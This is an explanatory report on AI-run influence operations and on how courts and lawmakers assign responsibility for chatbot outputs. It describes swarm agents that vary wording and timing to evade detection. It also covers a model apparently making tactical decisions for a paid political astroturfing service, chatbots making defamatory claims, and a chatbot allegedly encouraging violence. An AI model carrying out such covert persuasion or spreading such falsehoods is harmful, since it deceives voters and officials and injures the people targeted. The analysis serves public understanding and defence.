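Comment campaigns usually deliver a large number of messages before a deadline. A more automated operation could run fake personas that stay in a community for months. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions as they happen, need little human supervision, and can operate on several platforms.

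For example, one operator's agents might join a parents' group, a motorists' forum and a local party's page. Each would complain about the same proposed rule in terms familiar to its group. The operator's software would record which complaints drew sympathetic replies, drop the others, and have more agents repeat the successful ones. Anyone who belonged to two of the groups would see people who seemed to have little in common reach the same conclusion.

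Schroeder and colleagues call the result synthetic consensus. People sensibly treat agreement as a sign that a view may be right, because it is evidence when those who agree reached their views independently. A thousand personas run by one operator provide no more evidence than the operator alone, but readers can't see that one operator is behind them. Officials who follow social media to learn what voters want could be misled in the same way, as could ordinary people, who speak more freely when they think their neighbours agree with them.

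Older detection systems look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, for example by posting the same text at the same time. Agents that write differently from one another and post at different times would be harder to catch.

The paper presents these harms as conditional, and one of its examples is a reason not to assume that such operations work. Russia's Internet Research Agency used human staff to run a large influence operation on Twitter in 2016. Only 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI can overcome the limits of human labour that held the operation back.

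In October 2026, two of the same researchers and a new group of co-authors wrote that there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, describe four levels of automation:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
2. People direct a set of fake personas that have different identities.
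3. AI agents change their messages and targets in response to reactions, with less supervision.
4. AI agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

They regard the fourth level as speculative and expect mixed operations to come first, in which AI drafts messages and real activists or influencers choose some to post under their own names. These operations would be especially hard to expose because each account belongs to a real person who has approved the words.

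### How many people real operations reach

AI companies can see some of these operations because the operators use their models. In 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that used its model Claude to run more than 100 social media accounts for clients with political aims. Claude also made tactical decisions about how the accounts engaged with other users, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025). The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but that does not show that anyone changed their mind.

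Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine more influence operations. OpenAI published similar cases in *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Both companies rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content that stays in one community on one platform) to Category Six.

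| Operation | Methods | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts (Anthropic) | Batches of 50 posts written to look spontaneous | Category One, no real people reached |
| Likely Chinese accounts attacking US technology policy (OpenAI) | Short comments and cartoons on X | Category One, little or no engagement |
| French advertising agency (Anthropic) | About 70 fake news sites and more than 250 commenting accounts | Category Two, little engagement |
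| Election platform aimed at Malaysia (Anthropic) | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | Category Two, no evidence of spread to real communities |
| Russian campaign promoting a supposed think tank (OpenAI) | Social media posts and Telegram channels | Low Category Three, channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | Scripts for a local radio station | Category Four, daily FM broadcasts |

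The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages but found almost no audience, so producing text was evidently not its main difficulty. Across Anthropic's cases, radio and television stations with existing audiences had the widest real reach.

These cases may not be typical. AI companies can report only the operations they catch, and Anthropic stopped several before they had time to build an audience. More careful operators, or those who run a freely available model on their own computers, would not appear in these reports.

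Reach is also a poor measure of a campaign aimed at officials. The emails about gas heaters had to reach only the 13 members of one board. An operation that the public never notices could still matter if a few legislators believed its messages came from their constituents.

Anthropic adds that buying influence as a service gives the client plausible deniability. The French agency took different political sides for different audiences, apparently depending on who was paying. Anthropic could not confirm who the agency's customers were, so investigators still have to ask, as in Los Angeles, who was behind the campaign.

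### Defences and their costs

The most direct defence is to check that each comment comes from the person named on it. The Los Angeles agency is considering a secure portal and human verification for all submissions. Verification would stop much impersonation, but each extra step deters some real people, such as those who fear data leaks. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues note that millions of people online have no identity documents, and that dissidents and whistleblowers may need anonymity.

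Such losses can distort the count as well. In the invented example, suppose verification removes all 1,000 false comments but leads 50 of the 200 real commenters to give up. If 40 of those 50 were supporters, apparent support falls from 60 per cent to 53 per cent (80 out of 150). That is much closer to the truth than 10 per cent, but the difference would matter in a close dispute. Asking only for a postcode puts off fewer people, but a firm with a database of residents would already have their postcodes.

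Checking a random sample bothers far fewer people. If the board in the example picked 100 of its 1,200 comments at random and reached everyone named on them, it would expect to find about 83 false ones. With 400 answers, staff could estimate the false share to within about 5 percentage points, whether there were 20,000 comments or 200,000. But at the response rate in Los Angeles, they would have to contact nearly 14,000 people to get 400 replies, and those who replied might not be typical. Staff would do better to telephone a small sample repeatedly than to email a large one once.

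Trying to detect AI-written text is less promising. *Defending against AI Lobbyists*, a 2023 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, warns that detection would exclude people who use AI to express themselves or to translate. Schneier and Sanders argue that if a letter expresses what a real person means, it shouldn't matter whether a machine or a human assistant helped write it.

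California's governor approved Cabaldon's bill, SB 1159, on September 30, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). Under the law, terms such as "person" and "member of the public" exclude AI systems in the state's laws on open meetings, public records and rulemaking, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026). An agency can therefore disregard comments that an AI agent submits on its own behalf. The law would have helped less with the gas heater emails, which carried people's names, because staff would still have had to find out whether those people had agreed to the emails.

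Schneier and Sanders would instead expand the disclosure of lobbying relationships, increase the penalties for organisations that benefit when AI impersonates constituents, and expect those organisations to do more to avoid "unknowing" use of such methods. This puts the burden on the client and requires nothing more of residents. It also works whether or not a campaign used AI, and the board could still give weight to genuine opposition that a company had paid to organise. However, disclosure may deter people from funding an unpopular cause, and naming the client may not be enough. In the Bay Area, the client might have been the Common Sense Coalition, so a useful rule would also have to make the coalition disclose its funders.

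## How the law assigns automated outputs to people

If a rule exposed the funders behind a batch of emails, a regulator would know whose opinions it was reading. But someone harmed by an automated message or decision usually wants a remedy, such as a correction, a fresh decision or compensation. To get one from a court, they must show that the output legally counts as the act of a person or organisation. The law has several ways to establish this, most older than computers, and defendants have had little success arguing that an AI system acted by itself. Claims more often fail because the law doesn't cover the kind of harm, because the claimant can't prove what happened, or because the person responsible has immunity.

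### What an organisation's chatbot tells people

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight to a grandmother's funeral, that passengers could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused Moffatt's claim because its policy required passengers to apply before flying. It argued that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages and fees.

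The tribunal treated the answer as a negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and loses money as a result. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability, quotes tribunal member Christopher Rivers, who thought it "should be obvious" that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. He thought it made no difference whether the information came from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

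Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", and the case is famous for that phrase as though the airline had used it.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the rule helps only people who relied on a statement and lost money. Someone who votes differently because of what a party's chatbot told them has no such loss. Wrong advice from a government can be even harder to challenge in court. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder who had lost six months of disability payments by following a Navy employee's mistaken advice about how much he could earn. The court held that bad advice can't entitle anyone to money that Congress hasn't authorised. Someone who followed the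 same advice from a government chatbot would probably also be refused the money.

### Carelessness and defective products

A claimant can win a negligence case without proving that anyone made a false statement, but must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused reasonably foreseeable harm. Because the harm must be foreseeable, "nobody could have known" is a valid legal defence. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has used this defence against a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

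The argument that a harm was unforeseeable is stronger for a company whose chatbot answers questions on every subject than for an agency that runs one program for one purpose. The agency can test a screening program on past cases before using it, and it will struggle to call a harm unforeseeable if such a test would have revealed the problem.

Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries that a defective product causes, however careful the manufacturer was. Megan Garcia made a product liability claim, among others, against Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge rejected almost all of the defendants' requests to dismiss the case, according to Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, a statement from Garcia's side. The judge treated the app as a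 product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) concluded that liability for AI design was "no longer hypothetical". The parties settled two days after its publication, so no higher court has reviewed the ruling.

Product liability covers a product's design rather than the ideas it conveys, which limits its use against political messages. A claimant can object that a chatbot lacks an age check, but a political message usually causes harm through its content.

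Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by several US senators to broaden liability, so that both the makers and the users of advanced models would be civilly and criminally liable for misuse of the models.

### Chatbots that damage reputations

The law on reputation covers content, and German courts have already used it against AI companies. On 6 August 2025, Grok gave an X user a list of German institutions described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning organisation that denies receiving any public money. Hamburg's regional court prohibited xAI from repeating the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG Hamburg, 2025).

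The Hamburg court held that xAI was responsible for the posts, even though an AI had written them, because xAI operated the account and had made the posts its own by presenting them there. Readers might even trust Grok more than an ordinary account because of its self-description as fact-based. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* notes that xAI had the burden of proving the claim true and submitted no evidence. The court therefore treated the claim as false, and its order was only interim.

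LG München I (2026), a judgment of the Munich regional court, explains the reasoning much more fully. Two related publishing companies complained about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. Google's autocomplete suggested searching for the name of their online shop with the German word for "scam", and the summary for that search began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and unexpected bills. The AI had confused the publishers with unrelated firms, and none of the pages it linked to made that connection.

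Google argued that the links showed readers that the information came from other websites, and that users know they can't trust AI blindly. The court replied that the summary was Google's own statement, because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. Whoever makes a false statement isn't excused because readers could check it, and the summaries would be far less useful if readers had to open every link.

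German courts normally require a search engine to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich judges refused to extend this rule to AI summaries because it would leave some victims with nobody to sue. If a summary made a statement that the linked websites had never made, the victim could not sue those websites, and the rule would let Google leave the statement up unless it was plainly unlawful.

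The publishers' lawyers had already emailed complaints to Google on 2 February 2026, and it replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address. They then used its online form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

German law doesn't require fault for an order of this kind, so it probably wouldn't have helped xAI to tell the Hamburg court that someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission, which was its explanation for the "white genocide" posts. But both orders only prohibit repetition and don't award damages.

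Responsibility is harder to assign when users ask for the harmful content themselves. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing SpaceXSI (formerly xAI) over sexualised images of her that people made with Grok. Her claim is for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law, not defamation. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports the company's defence that it "did not determine the content" of users' prompts, and that sensible viewers would recognise the images still online as fictitious. Asato says the company rewrote users' requests to add graphic details and published the results from its own account. If she is right, the defence about prompts is much weaker.

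xAI has sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) contrasts this suit with cases in which claimants blame the company. A court could hold both the user and the company responsible, since a user's guilt doesn't show that the company took enough care.

American defamation law is harder on claimants. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A program has no state of mind, so the claimant must prove this about someone at the company. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled against the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The court noted that the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it, that OpenAI had warned users about errors,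 and that Walters had proved neither fault nor damage.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has got further in his suit against Google. He says its Bard chatbot spread false sexual assault accusations against him and linked him to a white supremacist. A Delaware judge let the case proceed on 24 July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its AI, and that the chatbot told him so. Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) examines this theory as a way to prove actual malice. The judge would not dismiss it before seeing evidence, but it looks weak. The chatbot could have made up its claim about Google, just as it allegedly made up the accusations against Starbuck, and Google's internal messages would be far better evidence.

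### California's ban on one excuse

A California statute, AB 316, took effect in January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the *California Civil Code*. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls the law, which she wrote, "a simple but powerful guardrail". The law bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this defence. It gave Air Canada as an example of one who had tried. Technology firms and the state's Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would also exclude relevant evidence about how an AI system worked. The California Legislature's *AB 316*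 (2025) records amendments in September 2025 that clarified which defences and evidence remain available.

The bill's final text lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability, and blame other people or companies. Suppose a landlord's screening program wrongly rejects a tenant. The landlord can't argue that the program made the decision by itself, but can argue that nobody could have foreseen the error or that the software company was at fault. The tenant still has to prove every part of the case. Even a group that supported the bill told the committee that the bill wouldn't make a claimant's case easier to prove.

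No reported ruling appears to have applied the law yet. The law permits "any other affirmative defense", which would presumably include an official's immunity. It governs only arguments in court, so a governor can still blame an algorithm at a press conference.

### The European Union's unfinished rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will extend strict liability to software, including AI. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must write it into national law. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. When judging whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after sale, so a manufacturer can't claim that learned behaviour isn't part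 of its product.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, and discrimination alone is not enough for a claim. It mostly would not have covered the Dutch parents who had to repay childcare benefits, because they had lost money and their main complaint was against the tax authority, not a software manufacturer.

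In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped people bring fault-based claims against deployers. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. People who sue a deployer for carelessness must therefore rely on national rules of proof.

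The EU's AI Act does impose duties on deployers. For high-risk systems, which include many used in welfare, recruitment, migration and attempts to influence voting, they must:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months;
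- tell people when they use the system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

Public authorities must also register their use of these systems. The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above.

Even then, regulators will do most of the enforcing, and each country decides how far it will fine its own public bodies. When the publishers sued Google, LG München I found that the Act added only the option of complaining to a regulator to their ordinary legal claims. The Act will be more useful to claimants as a source of evidence, if the logs still exist when they ask for them.

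### Labels and sponsors

For political messages, the law relies mainly on disclosure. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, with a lighter duty for obvious satire and art. Viewers can learn from a label that a video is artificial, but not who paid for it or whether a politician approved it. In one experiment described earlier, political messages were just as persuasive when labelled as AI-generated.

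A separate EU regulation, in force since October 2025, requires paid political advertising to identify its sponsor and, where relevant, whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. It covers messages intended to influence laws and regulations as well as elections. That would include some front groups' advertising, though ten companies can fund a coalition without any one of them controlling it. Google and Meta responded to the regulation by ending sales of political advertising in the EU.

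In the United States, federal rules require many paid campaign advertisements to name their funders, and more than half the states regulate political deepfakes. These state laws can conflict with free speech. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes after a man who had made a parody of Kamala Harris challenged it.

Rules about who is speaking may survive such challenges more easily than rules about content. Steve Kramer commissioned the calls imitating Joe Biden's voice, and the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million for disguising where they came from. It would have been the same offence if an impressionist had recorded the message. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in June 2025.

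### When the duty is clear but nobody answers

A claimant needs evidence even when the law is clear about who must answer. Piernot argued in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026) that EU law is getting better at identifying the organisation with the legal duty, but that this organisation often lacks the evidence to explain its own decision. A company may combine another firm's model with its own rules and data from several suppliers. Its logs often record the AI service's inputs and outputs but omit the model's version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the threshold that turned a score into a refusal.

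Suppose a program rejects a job applicant in spring and she sues in autumn. By then the supplier has updated the model and the employer has changed the threshold, so running her application again would only show what the new system does. If nobody recorded the old settings, even an honest employer can't reconstruct the decision, and a dishonest employer can use the missing records as an excuse not to try.

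Some agencies have the information but refuse to share it. *Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) describes how France's family benefits agency at first refused to release the code it used to score claimants, saying this would "give fraudsters the keys". The US tax agency won't release the training or methods behind its model for choosing whom to audit. People could use published criteria to avoid detection, but a judge or independent expert could examine the criteria in private. In the Netherlands, the indicators in a welfare fraud detection system called SyRI stayed secret until a court struck the system down in 2020, partly because it was too opaque.

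The claimant also needs the right to sue. TransUnion, an American credit agency, used software that compared consumers' names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. The software wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches, and 8,185 of them sued together. In 2021 the Supreme Court let 1,853 of them claim damages for the false alerts because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because the court decided that a label nobody else had seen was not a concrete enough harm. Someone on an agency's secret list could be unable to sue for the same reason.

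In 2022 the Supreme Court refused to let people seek damages from individual federal officials who retaliate against them for their speech. In the case about ChatGPT and the cancelled grants, the court attributed the labels to the government but didn't make the employees who compiled the lists pay anything. There are good reasons for some immunity, since officials who risked bankruptcy over every disputed decision might avoid making any. But it also allows the person who chose the criterion to lose in court without personally paying damages.

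Small harms are also hard to sue over. Many of the people compensated for Robodebt received too little to pay for an hour of a lawyer's time. A class action can combine such claims, and public officials can sue on everyone's behalf. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes coordinated lawsuits by eight state attorneys general against the company. But an attorney general who sues OpenAI may be less eager to sue the state's own governor. And in a case like the gas heater emails, nobody can sue the client until they know who it was.

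Remedies can also arrive too late. Grok's post about Campact had been online for seven weeks when the court acted, and a post like that could have affected an election in that time. Humanities grantees waited 13 months for a final ruling from the trial court. A museum that has cancelled an exhibition and dismissed its staff can't undo that when it gets the money back, so a government can get much of what it wanted even if it loses the case.

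### Making the AI a legal person

Some scholars think the law needs a new kind of defendant. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can separate. On this view, a society could require an AI system to pay for harm without giving it the right to vote or first deciding whether it is conscious.

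Leibo and colleagues' best example is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there may be no owner to sue. Courts faced a similar problem with ships whose owners were abroad or hidden behind shell companies. They let claimants sue the ship itself, which officials could seize and sell to pay the debt. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could likewise seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

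One weakness of the analogy is that software is easy to copy. Seizing a ship works because the ship is valuable and its owner wants it back, but whoever controls a seized agent can start another one. Only the agent's money would be worth seizing, and its creators could arrange for it to have very little.

In a hypothetical case, a ministry hires an AI company with legal personhood and $50,000 in assets to assess benefit claims, and the company wrongly denies families $2 million. If only the AI company is liable, the families recover 2.5 per cent of their losses, and the minister can point to a defendant that has lost in court and paid all it had. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warns that personhood could let those who profited from AI "ultimately avoid liability" for what they created.

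Lawmakers could require insurance, or keep the owners and deployers liable alongside the AI. Either would protect victims, but when the owners are known, keeping them liable would leave little reason to give the AI its own legal personality. In the political cases covered so far, the difficulty was proving what known people had done or finding out who had paid them. None of the cases involved an AI agent without an owner.

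Personhood might even weaken AB 316, which lets a defendant blame "any other person or entity". If an AI system were a legal person, its user could try to revive the forbidden defence by blaming the system as another entity. This may soon matter in practice, because Claims Journal reports that in July 2026 Delaware officials announced a plan for a legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously.

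*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as actors in society, alongside people, states and businesses, without making them legal persons. It notes that the rules for giving reasons and for judicial review still assume human officials. The paper describes this assumption as a strain on the law, but for contested political acts it is also a useful protection, because a court can ask an official what they wanted.

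### Which step each remedy blocks

The main proposals interfere with different steps of the manoeuvre, from choosing a goal and a system to disowning the act.

| Remedy | Step it makes harder | How an official might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Named responsible official | Disowning the act | Name a junior employee with no control |
| Retained prompts and logs | Hiding the choice of goal | Use a vague prompt, or give the real instruction in person |
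| Strict liability | Avoiding compensation by disowning the act | Let the treasury pay |
| Public register | Choosing and using a system secretly | Leave the system out, or describe it vaguely |
| Right to reasons | Acting on an output without justifying it | Send a standard explanation that software wrote |

Strict liability is the best of these for accident victims, because they don't have to find out whose fault the accident was. It is much less effective against a deliberate political act. If taxpayers pay the compensation, the official still benefits from the act and pays little for it. Making officials pay personally would change that, but would also punish honest mistakes.

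A register costs little and gives journalists and campaigners a starting point for investigation, but agencies often ignore duties to register their systems. Mark and Morison cite a Dutch audit which found that the public register listed only 5 per cent of the AI systems that agencies had reported to the auditors, and they describe the UK's register as still sparse. Barring agencies from relying on unregistered systems would give officials a reason to comply.

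California has recently strengthened workers' right to reasons. Hale (2026), in *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, reports that the governor has signed SB 947, which stops employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, explain that an employer who relies primarily on software must have a person corroborate the output, must tell the worker that software was used, and must describe the data behind the decision if the worker asks. This gives the worker something specific to dispute, but corroboration can become a formality, and a description of the data needn't include the employer's motive.

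Prompts and logs are the best evidence of motive, as the humanities grants showed. In *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, Sill (2026) argues that agencies should be legally accountable for their vendors' AI as well as their own. Contracts would then have to require vendors to keep prompts, versions and thresholds and hand them over. Six months is a short time to keep these records. The evidence about ChatGPT in the grants case emerged more than eight months after the cancellations, and an agency with a six-month rule could have deleted all its records by then if no lawsuit was under way.

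Stored prompts are of limited use if nobody has to explain them, so a named official should be responsible for explaining them. The official should be whoever approved the goal and had the power to stop the system, and their name should appear on the letter people receive. If the humanities grantees had received a letter naming the person who approved the question to ChatGPT, and had a right to see that question, they would have known most of what they later had to sue to learn.
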